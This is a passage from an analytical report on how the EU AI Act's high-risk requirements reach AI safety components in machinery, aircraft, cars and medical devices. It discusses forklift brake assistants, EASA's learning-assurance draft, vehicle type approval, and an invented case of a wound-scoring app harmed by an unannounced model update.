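This option has little practical value for now. The delegated acts that will create those requirements don't exist yet, and the only AI Act standard cited so far, EN 18286, doesn't cover how well a brake detects people. Ståhl and Romani are also right that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't contain.

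The existing requirements of machinery law apply regardless. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. For the brake, that would include published research on how person detectors fail, even though no standard yet requires manufacturers to read it.

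### The industry's case

DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, welcomes the move in its statement *AI omnibus* (2026), saying it ends double conformity assessment. It estimates the saving for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €600,000 in the first year. Some in industry wanted to go further, and a submission in the Bundestag lobby register called for the Section B approach to apply to every product law in Annex I.

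"Double conformity assessment" is an exaggeration, because products in Section A go through a single procedure, as medical devices do. Parliament and the Council state in the amendment's preamble that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. If the delegated acts carry over the AI Act's requirements faithfully, most of the work will return in August 2028. DIGITALEUROPE's figure can hold in the long run only if most of the €600,000 pays for duplicated work, or if the new requirements are weaker than the AI Act's.

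Some of the duplication is real. Manufacturers would have faced two definitions of a safety component and two of a substantial modification. Notified bodies would have needed a designation under the AI Act as well as the one they hold for machinery, and medical device companies now fear a bottleneck from this same requirement. The AI Act's new list of codes for designating notified bodies has none for machinery, so the forklift's assessor won't have to apply for an AI Act designation.

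The industry also argues that where the brake assistant is optional, a manufacturer can leave it out if complying with the rules is too expensive. If compliance cost €600,000 and the company sold 300 trucks with the brake in the first year, it would have to add €2,000 to the price of each to recover the cost that year. Some warehouses would buy the truck without the brake, and the worker behind the boxes would depend entirely on the driver.

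This is a good reason to keep the procedure cheap, but not to set weak requirements, because an emergency brake that often fails to detect people can be worse than no emergency brake if drivers come to rely on it.

### Is a brake assistant a safety component?

The delegated acts will cover only AI systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, so the AI Act's definitions still determine which brakes must meet the new requirements.

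The brake can be high-risk under the AI Act only if it is a safety component or a product in its own right. Under the Machinery Regulation, only a component sold independently can be a safety component. But the legal news service Mondaq reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, only the AI Act's definition matters for this classification. A brake that the forklift's manufacturer builds in can therefore be a safety component under the AI Act even though it isn't one under machinery law.

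Under Article 3(14) of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers them. According to Recital 7 of the amendment, the provider determines the intended purpose, and systems meant solely for functions such as user assistance, automation or convenience don't fulfil a safety function.

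A manufacturer shouldn't be able to claim this exclusion by calling the brake "driver assistance." The binding text, in Article 6(1a), excludes only systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, and stopping a forklift before it hits somebody is a safety-related aspect. The Commission's draft guidelines support this reading. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, they list AI-based collision detection in machinery as an example of a safety component.

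A system sold for efficiency is a harder case. Suppose an AI system sets each truck's speed to keep goods moving and slows trucks in crowded aisles to prevent congestion. Its stated purpose has nothing to do with safety. However, Article 6(1b) overrides the exclusion if a failure would endanger health and safety, as it clearly would if it sent a truck into a crowded aisle at full speed.

Article 6(1b) doesn't mention property, although Article 3(14) does. If the only danger from a failed efficiency system is that a truck might scrape a shelf, the system probably stays outside the definition.

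The brake assistant's purpose alone makes it a safety component, even if its failure would only leave the truck as safe as one without it. But failure could also make the truck more dangerous. A forklift driver could come to rely on the brake and pay less attention, like the operator in Tempe. The brake can also fail by stopping a loaded truck so abruptly that the load falls off.

Ståhl and Romani warn that any *further* narrowing of the definition could exclude AI-supported braking. That may be true, but the 2026 definition doesn't exclude it. Article 6(1b) also makes the new definition less restrictive than it sounds in recital 7.

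### Outside assessment and "self-evolving" behaviour

The second condition for high-risk status is that machinery law requires a third-party assessment. This condition could exclude far more brakes than the definition of a safety component does.

Part A of Annex I to the Machinery Regulation lists products that a notified body must always assess. It includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. For a machine, the notified body has to examine only the learned system. Part B lists products that manufacturers may assess without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. It includes devices that detect people. An ordinary forklift is on neither list, so its manufacturer assesses it without a notified body.

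Most networks stop learning before they go on sale. How EU machinery law treats the brake depends on who sells it and on whether a network that has stopped learning counts as self-evolving.

| How the brake is sold | If a frozen network counts as self-evolving | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, as a safety component | Notified body required; high-risk | Self-assessment possible with full harmonised standards; still high-risk on the Commission's reading |
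| Built in by the forklift's manufacturer | Notified body required for the brake system; high-risk | Manufacturer assesses the whole truck itself; not high-risk |

The bottom right cell is a serious gap. A brake in that cell would need no outside assessment, and the delegated acts would not apply to it, even if the Commission copied the AI Act exactly. The rule on recording safety-related decisions might not apply either, because it also depends on self-evolving behaviour. An identical brake sold separately would be high-risk. The gap would have been just as large without the move from Section A to Section B.

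The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) favours a reading based on what a system can do, not only on when it learns, so a frozen network could still fall under Part A. Intertek has a commercial interest in broad assessment duties, but the purpose of the regulation supports this reading. The criteria for Part A include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technologies. Both apply to a frozen network as much as to one that keeps learning.

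The wording, however, seems to favour the narrow reading. "Self-evolving" is an odd description of software that does not change. The regulation's rules on risk assessment also link the term to hazards that arise from an intended evolution during the machine's life. If legislators had meant all machine learning, they could have left out "self-evolving". Still, the broad reading seems closer to the rule's purpose.

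Manufacturers can't yet consult the European Commission's guidance on AI safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission has published four chapters of its guide, on topics such as cybersecurity and seat restraints. In October 2026, the group writing the guide had not fully approved the AI text. The complete guide is due by the end of 2026, only weeks before the regulation applies, and it won't be binding.

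The Commission has the firmer option of amending Annex I by delegated act to name frozen networks explicitly. Until it does, a cautious forklift manufacturer would involve a notified body, while a competitor with the same brake could argue that its network doesn't evolve and avoid the fee.

### When the brake misses someone without a defect

Suppose investigators examine the truck after the near miss and find that the camera works and the software runs as its developers built it, but the network didn't recognise a person half hidden by boxes. Is that a failure?

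The Commission's draft guidelines count false negatives as failures or malfunctions for classification under the AI Act. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation is less clear. It refers to faults in the hardware or logic and to errors in the logic, so lawyers could repeat car engineers' dispute over faults and functional insufficiencies.

They would have less reason to, because the same section of Annex III begins with a general rule that control systems must prevent hazardous situations from arising, whatever the cause. In this respect, machinery law suits learned components better than the car standards, which split coverage of the same miss between two documents.

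Nobody can fully comply with such a broad rule, because no camera system recognises every person in every position. Where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close to it as possible, but it doesn't specify how many missed people are acceptable.

Machine-control standards don't supply that number either. ISO 13849, a widely used standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by performance level, from *a* (lowest) to *e* (highest). Each level corresponds to a range for the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. At level *d*, for instance, it must be below one in a million. Engineers estimate this probability from factors such as component reliability, redundant channels and how well the system detects its own faults. They also follow a disciplined process for developing software.

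This method suits faults such as a stuck relay or a dead sensor, but it doesn't measure how often a fully working network fails to recognise a person. Suppose ten people an hour cross the truck's path, and the network misses one in 1,000. That is one miss every 100 hours, or 10,000 times the limit for level *d*. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because a miss leads to an injury only if the driver also fails to brake. Even so, a brake with reliable electronics could earn a high performance level and still regularly fail to detect people.

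IBF Solutions lists two documents that address machine learning more directly. ISO/TR 22100-5, from 2021, covers how machine learning affects machine safety, and its contents also appear in the draft of a new edition of EN ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machines. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, describes the properties and risk factors of AI in safety functions and methods for using it there. Both are technical reports, which inform engineers but set no requirements. The forklift's manufacturer still has to decide how often the brake may acceptably miss a person and, if a notified body must assess the brake, persuade that body that the rate is low enough.

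## Cars and aircraft: AI Act requirements applied through sector law

Like machinery, cars and aircraft are in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, but legislators gave the Commission no deadline for writing the Act's high-risk requirements into vehicle and aviation law.

### What "taken into account" means

Articles 102 to 109 of the AI Act amend eight EU laws on aviation security, farm vehicles, motorcycles, marine equipment, railways, the approval of motor vehicles, vehicle safety and civil aviation. Each amendment adds nearly the same provision, under which the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts certain detailed rules on AI systems that are safety components.

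This duty falls on the Commission, not on manufacturers. When the Commission writes new rules for a sector, it has to consider each requirement, but it may adapt a requirement to the sector or leave it out for a good reason. If the Commission ignored the requirements altogether, a court could probably annul the new rules. Until such rules exist, a carmaker that trains a pedestrian detector on poor data does not breach any requirement of the AI Act.

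The Commission's duty for cars and aircraft is weaker than its duty for machinery, where it must write rules that reflect the Act's requirements. For cars and aircraft, it has to consider the requirements only if it decides to write rules on AI. The duty also covers only Articles 8 to 15, which excludes, for instance, the articles on quality management and monitoring after sale. This second difference probably matters less, because vehicle and aviation law already have their own systems for monitoring and reporting.

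Article 108 of the AI Act originally covered aviation rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU corrected it to cover seven more articles of the EU's main aviation regulation, including those on air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. Before the correction, the Commission would have had to consider the AI Act when writing rules for a network that spots obstacles from the cockpit, but not for one that spots debris from beside the runway. According to the preamble, the Commission should respect the technical specifics of aviation and not interfere with the sector's existing authorities and procedures.

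The exemption for Section B covers only high-risk systems. An airline that gives its mechanics a chatbot for searching manuals must therefore take measures to support their AI literacy under Article 4 of the Act. The Act imposes no such duty for a high-risk network that helps to steer the aircraft, although aviation law has its own rules on training pilots.

### Why DO-178C does not fit a trained network

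Aviation authorities have long accepted DO-178C as a way to show that airborne software is safe enough. RTCA, a US standards organisation, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. The standard has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure has no effect on safety.

Engineers who follow DO-178C start with what the system must do, break this down into increasingly detailed requirements, and then write the code. At the more demanding levels, they must trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They derive tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests run. If some code never runs, either a test is missing or the program contains code that no requirement calls for.

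ACAS Xu is a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. An early version used a table of about two gigabytes that scored each possible piece of advice in each situation. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers that describe the distance to the other aircraft, the angles between the two aircraft, and their speeds. It then scores five options: a weak or strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, or doing nothing.

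Each network has six layers of 50 artificial neurons, so the number of weights, the values learned in training, is:

5 × 50 + 5 × (50 × 50) + 50 × 5 = 13,000

The code that uses these weights is short. It repeatedly multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero. A handful of tests would run every line, even if someone had replaced all 13,000 weights with random numbers and the drone might therefore turn towards the other aircraft.

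Requirements also can't be traced to specific parts of the network. "Turn away from an aircraft approaching from the right" is a sensible requirement, but no line of code or group of weights fulfils it, because nearly all the weights contribute to every piece of advice. DO-178C allows for data that control how a program behaves. The original table fits that category because an engineer can check each entry separately, but a single weight has no correct value to check it against.

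DO-178C therefore still works for the code that runs the network, but it does little to show whether the network gives good advice. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University checked this with a program called Reluplex, proving that some of these networks behave as intended over whole ranges of inputs, not just at tested points. They also found a situation in which one network gave advice it should not have given, which running every line of code would not have revealed.

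ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case, because the table supplies the right answers and each network has only five inputs. A network that finds a runway in a camera image may have a million inputs, and nobody has a table of correct answers for every possible image. Proofs of this kind are far harder for such a network, so the evidence has to come largely from the data and how engineers trained it.

### The EU aviation regulator's proposal

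The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs and drafts aviation rules. EASA says in its terms of reference for AI rules that it will base them on the second issue of its machine learning concept paper, published in 2024. The paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with people as a team. It leaves more autonomous systems for later.

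The central idea of the concept paper is "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. For the collision-avoidance networks, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Engineers define the distances, angles and speeds at which the networks must work.
2. They set requirements for the data, for example that the data include enough near-collisions, and check that the data meet them.
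3. They train the networks and test them on separate data.
4. They install the networks on the drone's computer and check that they still behave as they did in training.
5. They go back over the data and the training to confirm that both were adequate.

DO-178C can still govern the code in step 4. The other steps give an assessor something to examine that DO-178C doesn't ask for.

EASA turned these ideas into draft rules in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025 according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). On its page about the notice, EASA describes the draft as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The agency's November 2025 slides show that it reviewed its earlier objectives one by one, keeping some and moving others. For instance, it moved overreliance on AI to its objectives on human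 factors.

EASA's notice proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI, with guidance on how to meet them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA regards this common framework for all aviation sectors as the most significant change in the proposal. The framework still has to be linked to each sector's rules, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to do this. The notice is a draft for comment, so it doesn't bind aircraft makers.

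EASA can still regulate learned components in aircraft. If a design has a novel feature that the existing rules don't adequately cover, EASA can impose special conditions on that design. This works while applications are few, but each applicant has to negotiate its own conditions, and competitors may get different ones.

### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

EASA's specifications set goals, but manufacturers also need an agreed method for reaching them. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee of members from industry, authorities and universities to write one. The committee first studied why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI, according to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*.

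The resulting standard is numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. It is meant to add a development process for machine learning between the existing standards for whole aircraft systems and those for software and hardware. Engineers would still apply DO-178C, but after they had specified, trained and checked the network.

EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft of the standard in August 2025. Slides from the same month in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE lists a separate volume of supporting information as a draft due in June 2027. A report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due the same month. An aircraft maker that used this method therefore could not rely on the standard alone.

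### What EU type approval asks of a self-driving car

The EU has had binding rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that operate in a defined area, vehicles that travel a fixed route, and cars that park themselves.

These rules avoid the dispute over whether failing to detect a pedestrian is a fault under ISO 26262 or an insufficiency under ISO 21448, because the manufacturer must address both malfunctions and "operational safety", which expressly includes false and missed detections. Its analysis must also cover tampering and cyberattacks, and its safety and cybersecurity departments must have effective channels of communication. These requirements would make it harder for each department to leave the risk of altered road signs to the other.

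The manufacturer must show that its system doesn't increase the risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The second condition prevents a system from making up for poor performance at crossings with excellent performance on empty roads.

The rules treat a learned component mostly like any other part. However, one line requires that if the system uses algorithms that continue to learn, the manufacturer must document how it processes the data. This line wouldn't apply to a frozen network.

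| AI Act requirement | Counterpart for driverless cars | What has no counterpart yet |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Hazard analysis and a certified safety management system | Most risks to fundamental rights |
| Training data | Documents on data processing, if the system keeps learning | Representative data and checks for bias |
| Technical documentation | A detailed file, kept for ten years after production ends | A description of the training data |
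| Logs | Records of events such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres | A general duty to log whatever helps to identify risks |
| Information for users | An operating manual with the system's limits | Performance for particular groups of people |
| Human oversight | Passengers can ask the car to stop, and an operator may assist | Help in interpreting the network's output |
| Accuracy and robustness | No more risk than with a human driver | Declared accuracy figures for the AI system |

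The missing rules on training data matter most. A car might detect adults well but often miss people in wheelchairs. The regulation names wheelchair users among the road users a car must detect, so an authority could refuse approval if it noticed the problem. But the authority doesn't have to examine whether the training images included enough wheelchairs. It spot-checks the manufacturer's safety argument and arranges tests of selected functions, so it may never find the problem.

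### Self-parking cars and the smallest pedestrian

Until 2026, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type in the EU per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared the way for lifting that limit for self-parking cars and added tests for them.

In several tests, the assessor puts the "smallest relevant object" around the car or in its path. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking function can detect and react to. If the network can't detect a crawling toddler, the manufacturer could specify a larger child, and the car could pass those tests.

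Other provisions should prevent this. The car must avoid all collisions with road users in its path, and the authority sets the pass criteria and may ask for more scenarios. A good assessor would ask why the smallest object wasn't a toddler. Still, with a rule on training data, the question would come up earlier, when the manufacturer could more easily add pictures of toddlers.

The preamble to these changes doesn't mention the AI Act. The Commission had no duty to consider the Act when it adopted them in March 2026, because Articles 102 to 109, which now require it to do so for such rules, began to apply only on 27 July.

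### The UN rules on automated driving

Many vehicle rules come from the United Nations rather than the EU. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The regulations come in two versions because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others, such as the US, let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

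The version for countries with type approval, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July. It becomes binding six months later unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

The regulation relies less on fixed tests than older vehicle rules do, and more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring on the road, according to *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects UN documents on vehicles. The version for self-certifying countries also calls for validation in simulation, on test tracks and in real traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary in *ADS* (2026). In November 2026 the forum received a long guidance document on how to apply the rules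 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

Making vehicle rules through the UN could weaken the duty to take the AI Act into account. The duty applies when the Commission adopts rules, but the Commission can hardly rewrite a finished UN regulation when adding it to EU law. According to a 2025 EU text on EUR-Lex, the UN regulations then under discussion would "decisively influence" EU law on type approval. If the EU wants rules on training data in UN Regulation 185, it has to negotiate them in Geneva.

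Cars with a human driver come under other rules. UN Regulation 171 covers hands-off driving, and the European Union applies its technical requirements only to cars that have such a system. A UN working group agreed in November 2026 that night tests with pedestrians are a priority for emergency braking. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group wants the new rules to enter into force in September 2028, with a transition of two to three years. Such tests would do more to protect pedestrians in dark clothing than most of the AI Act's general requirements.

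### Can the authorities audit a learned component?

The value of safety management and safety arguments depends on who checks them. In March 2025 the UK and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI in vehicles because approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. In the proposal (GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, 2025), they also warned that general AI laws may not suit the car industry. A year later, the Swedish representative said that the forum would eventually have to clarify how authorities should assess AI.

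An April 2026 draft from the group, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, identifies 23 risks, from poisoned training data to insufficient tests, and matches them with possible remedies in ISO/PAS 8800, the AI Act and other documents. According to another draft from the same month, current rules may need evaluation because AI has its own testing and updating needs.

The group's main document was still unfinished in June (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI informal group status report to WP.29*, 2026), and the group has until June 2027 to submit it (GlobalAutoRegs, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The document will be non-binding guidance. UN Regulation 185 could therefore enter into force months before the people who apply it have an agreed way to examine a manufacturer's training process.

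### Leaving AI to the sector regulator

The two sectors compare as follows at the end of 2026.

| | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The UN forum and the Commission | The Commission, from EASA's drafts, and EASA itself for technical specifications |
| Who checks the design | National approval authorities and the testing organisations they appoint | EASA |
| Binding rules today | Detailed rules for driverless cars, with little on learning | General airworthiness rules, with special conditions for novel designs |
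| Rules on training data | None yet | In EASA's draft |
| Main gap | Authorities have no agreed way to audit training | No binding rules specific to learned components |

The argument for sector regulators is that they know the product. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which gives an engineer little guidance. Vehicle law turns this into a comparison with human drivers, and EASA is turning the Act's data requirements into steps an aircraft maker can follow. Cars and aircraft also cross borders, so a manufacturer gains more from one international rule than from an EU rule that other countries don't recognise.

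*The AI Act between Digital and Sectoral Regulations* (Hacker, 2024), a study commissioned by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, criticised poor coordination between the Act and other EU laws. It examined digital laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation, as well as the rules for finance, medicine and cars. The Commission could address this criticism without applying the AI Act directly to cars, by writing the Act's requirements into vehicle law promptly and in terms that engineers recognise.

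In aviation, coordination has improved since Hacker wrote. EASA drafted its proposal in direct response to the AI Act, and legislators closed the gaps in Article 108. EASA also both drafts the specifications and certifies the designs, so it is likely to notice when a requirement doesn't work. The weakness is that neither the Commission nor EASA has a binding deadline to finish.

Hacker's criticism still applies to cars. The UN group's catalogue lists the AI Act as one reference among many, and no binding vehicle rule yet contains the Act's requirements on data. Those requirements might be unnecessary if tests could easily show that the finished car drives safely, but such tests can take millions of kilometres, as with hands-off driving. This is partly why the UN rules rely on safety management and documented arguments. To judge those for a learned component, an authority has to understand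 how the manufacturer trained it.

The new Article 60a of the AI Act lets EU countries allow manufacturers to test AI in cars, aircraft and other Section B products in real conditions, to check whether it meets Articles 8 to 15. The manufacturer must first agree a testing plan with the authority. These tests could give authorities practice with the requirements before they become binding.

A deadline like the one for machinery would help more, though it would have to leave time for negotiations at the UN. The group responsible for UN Regulation 185 expects to complete its next amendments by January 2029, five months after the AI Act's requirements begin to apply to lifts and medical devices. It hasn't committed to including rules on AI in them.

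## A bought-in model that changes after sale: duties and liability

The following example is invented. It is set in the EU in late 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to medical devices.

A company sells an app that checks surgical wounds for infection. Patients photograph their wounds at home, and the app sends each picture to a general-purpose AI model that runs on another company's servers. The model returns a score from 0 to 100 for how likely an infection is, and the app alerts the patient's clinic if the score is 60 or more.

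In November, the supplier replaces the model with a newer version under the same name. A week later, a patient photographs an infected wound. The old model would have scored it 70, but the new one scores it 52. The clinic gets no alert, and the patient ends up in intensive care with sepsis.

The new model is actually better than the old one. Suppose somebody had tested both on 1,000 photographs, 200 of them of infected wounds.

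| | Old model, threshold 60 | New model, threshold 60 | New model, threshold 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected wounds flagged, out of 200 | 180 | 140 | 188 |
| Clean wounds flagged, out of 800 | 80 | 16 | 56 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 90.0% | 92.4% | 93.2% |

With the threshold left at 60, overall accuracy rose, but missed infections tripled from 20 to 60. A threshold of 45 would have made the app better on every measure. Nobody lowered it, because the supplier didn't know about the threshold and the app company didn't know about the update.

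### What the supplier has to hand over

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, classifies a model like this as "software of unknown provenance". The term covers generally available software not developed for a medical device, and older software without adequate development records. The app company has to specify what it needs from the model, record the exact version and review any list of known faults the supplier publishes. If the model changes, the company has to analyse whether the change creates new hazards.

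IEC 62304 gives the supplier no duties, so if the supplier publishes no list of faults, the company has nothing to review. The company also can't record an exact version if the supplier replaces the model under an unchanged name. The company therefore had a problem under the standard even before the update.

Suppose a carmaker used the same model to read the text on roadworks signs. ISO 26262 calls a part developed without knowledge of the final vehicle a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle, including the safety requirements the part will have to meet, and develops the part to fit them. It gives these assumptions to the carmaker, which has to check that they hold in its car. A general-purpose model is unlikely to come with a list of such assumptions. The carmaker could instead try to qualify the model as existing software by specifying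 what it needs and testing for it, but that evidence is valid only while the model stays unchanged.

Both standards are voluntary, but the AI Act gives the supplier legal duties. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, names suppliers of AI models but doesn't list what they must disclose.

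Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that a supplier has to answer only requests tied to a specific duty of the provider, and that the provider may ask for more when the part has a greater influence on the product's risk. The wound app depends on the model for every score, so by that measure its maker could ask for a lot, such as test results and procedures. But suppliers may consider performance figures commercially sensitive. The Act's preamble protects their trade secrets, although the corresponding clause in Article 25 mentions only paragraphs 2 and 3, not the paragraph on written agreements.

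An app company that rents the model through a cloud service may have no contract with the model's maker, yet Article 25(4) seems to require an agreement with each supplier. Schnurr considers this unworkable in long supply chains and proposes that each firm get information from its direct supplier. This would be practical, but the Act has few rules on what the firms further up the chain owe each other.

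Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties that apply whether or not the use is high-risk. They must give companies that build on their models documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations, and keep it up to date. These duties should also benefit the carmaker, to which Article 25 doesn't apply because cars are in Section B. However, this general documentation might describe the model's training data and the formats it accepts, but it is unlikely to explain how the model scores infected wounds.

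| Rules | What the supplier hands over | If its assumptions don't fit the product |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, element out of context | Its assumptions about the vehicle, and evidence based on them | The supplier changes the part or the carmaker changes the vehicle |
| IEC 62304 | Nothing | The device company adds protection or chooses another part |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Whatever the provider needs in order to comply, as agreed in writing | The provider remains responsible for compliance |
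| AI Act, general-purpose models | General documentation | No specific rule |

### An assumption nobody wrote down

The supplier had assumed that people would read the model's answers. A nurse who saw a score of 52 next to a photograph of a red, swollen wound would probably have looked more closely, but the app only compared the score with 60. ISO 26262 requires a supplier to state such an assumption and the carmaker to check it. The AI Act has no equivalent step, though a careful written agreement could include one.

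If the supplier's terms of use rule out medical applications, the effect depends on which paragraph of Article 25 applies. Paragraph 2 covers a company that turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. Paragraph 4, on written agreements, has no such exception.

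Schnurr would let suppliers exclude high-risk uses under paragraph 4 as well, unless they market their product for such uses or knowingly accept them. This seems fair to a supplier that has never heard of the wound app. The app company would still be responsible for its product, but would not have the supplier's help. Schnurr wrote for CERRE, a think tank, in a series supported or advised by members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in limiting suppliers' duties.

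Neither paragraph expressly requires the supplier to announce an update. The app company therefore needs a contract that guarantees notice, access to the new version for testing, and continued use of the old version in the meantime. The company can't keep the old version forever, because the supplier will eventually retire it and may stop fixing its security flaws.

### When an update needs a new assessment

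Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a supplier's replacement of a general-purpose model as an unclear case, because its status depends on what was anticipated in the first assessment. The wound app's update was unplanned and tripled the number of missed infections, so it is almost certainly a substantial modification.

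It is less obvious who made the modification. Under Article 25(1), any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider loses that role. The better reading is probably that the supplier changed its own model, and the app company changed the app by letting the new version into it. A literal reading could make the supplier the provider of a medical app it doesn't know exists.

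EU device law treats changes differently depending on the device's risk class. For the highest-risk devices, a notified body must approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For lower classes, the manufacturer must inform the notified body of planned substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices. The MDCG has published examples of significant and minor software changes, with a flowchart, which Schnurr recommends as a model for the AI Act. But that guidance was written for devices still sold under pre-MDR certificates, so it helps only indirectly with a new app.

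| Change to the wound app | New assessment under the AI Act? | Notified body involved under device law? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster servers, identical scores | No | No |
| New model, threshold still 60 | Yes, unless planned and assessed in advance | Very probably |
| New model, threshold 45 | Unclear | Probably, because performance changes |
| App also checks diabetic foot ulcers | Yes, because the purpose changes | Yes |

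The third row is a hard case because the change makes the app safer. The Commission's Blue Guide, its general guidance on EU product rules, treats a modified product as new only if the hazard has changed or the risk has increased, so the improvement wouldn't count as a substantial modification. The AI Act's definition refers to changes that affect compliance, but doesn't specify whether the effect must be negative. Counting only negative effects would be better for patients, because the company could otherwise save money by keeping the worse version. Even a full reassessment should cost less than the first one, because under the Blue Guide manufacturers needn't repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

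Companies that alter a general-purpose model itself face another threshold, set by Commission guidelines of July 2025 rather than by the Act. Under the guidelines, a company may become the provider of the altered model if it changes the model significantly, for instance in its capabilities. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, describes a scenario in which a company becomes the provider of a new model because its modification uses a third of the original computing effort. The threshold helps determine who must document the model, but not whether the app is still safe. If the app company trained the model further on a few thousand wound photographs, it would come nowhere near that figure, yet the training could change every infection score.

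### Change plans approved in advance

As with the melanoma program, the app company could have its planned changes assessed at the outset. The Act mentions this option explicitly only for systems that continue to learn after sale, but its definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes of any kind. Schnurr also thinks an update covered by a change plan declared beforehand would probably not be a substantial modification. In the US, the FDA can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and their possible effects.

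For the wound app, a plan might allow a new model if it misses no more than 10% of infections and flags no more than 12% of clean wounds on a fixed set of test photographs. The company could adjust the threshold first. The new model would fail with a threshold of 60 but pass with one of 45. With only 200 infected wounds in the test set, a measured miss rate of 10% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the company might want a larger set. The plan also works only if the company can test the model before patients use it, which again depends on the supplier giving notice.

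Small updates can add up to a large change. If each new version is allowed to miss one percentage point more infections than the last, ten updates could take the miss rate from 10% to 20%. Schnurr suggests periodically checking whether minor changes have become substantial in total, but notes that this would create extra work. A simpler safeguard is to compare every version with the one the notified body originally assessed.

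Change plans can also miss effects on other products. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and another on the ward uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds. The first supplier improves its system's accuracy for elderly patients within an approved plan. This shifts the estimates, so the unchanged ward system may perform worse. Patients may then be less safe, even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

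### Gaps in specification, moral responsibility and liability

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) distinguish three kinds of gap that can arise when an autonomous system hurts someone. They trace all three to the complexity of the system and its surroundings, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines. Their analysis covers advisory systems as well as self-driving cars.

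A semantic gap is a difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. In the wound app, everyone intended infected wounds to trigger an alert, but nobody specified that a score of 60 should mean the same thing after an update. This gap was easy to close, but specifying what an infected wound looks like on every kind of skin and in every light would be much harder.

A responsibility gap exists when nobody had enough control over an outcome, or enough knowledge of it, to deserve moral blame. In the example, the app company deserves some blame, so there is no responsibility gap. The company didn't know about the update, but Burton and colleagues note that negligent ignorance is no excuse. It chose to rely on a model that could change without warning, and it could have checked the scores daily with a few standard photographs. The supplier didn't know about the app and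 deserves little blame unless it knew that customers relied on stable scores.

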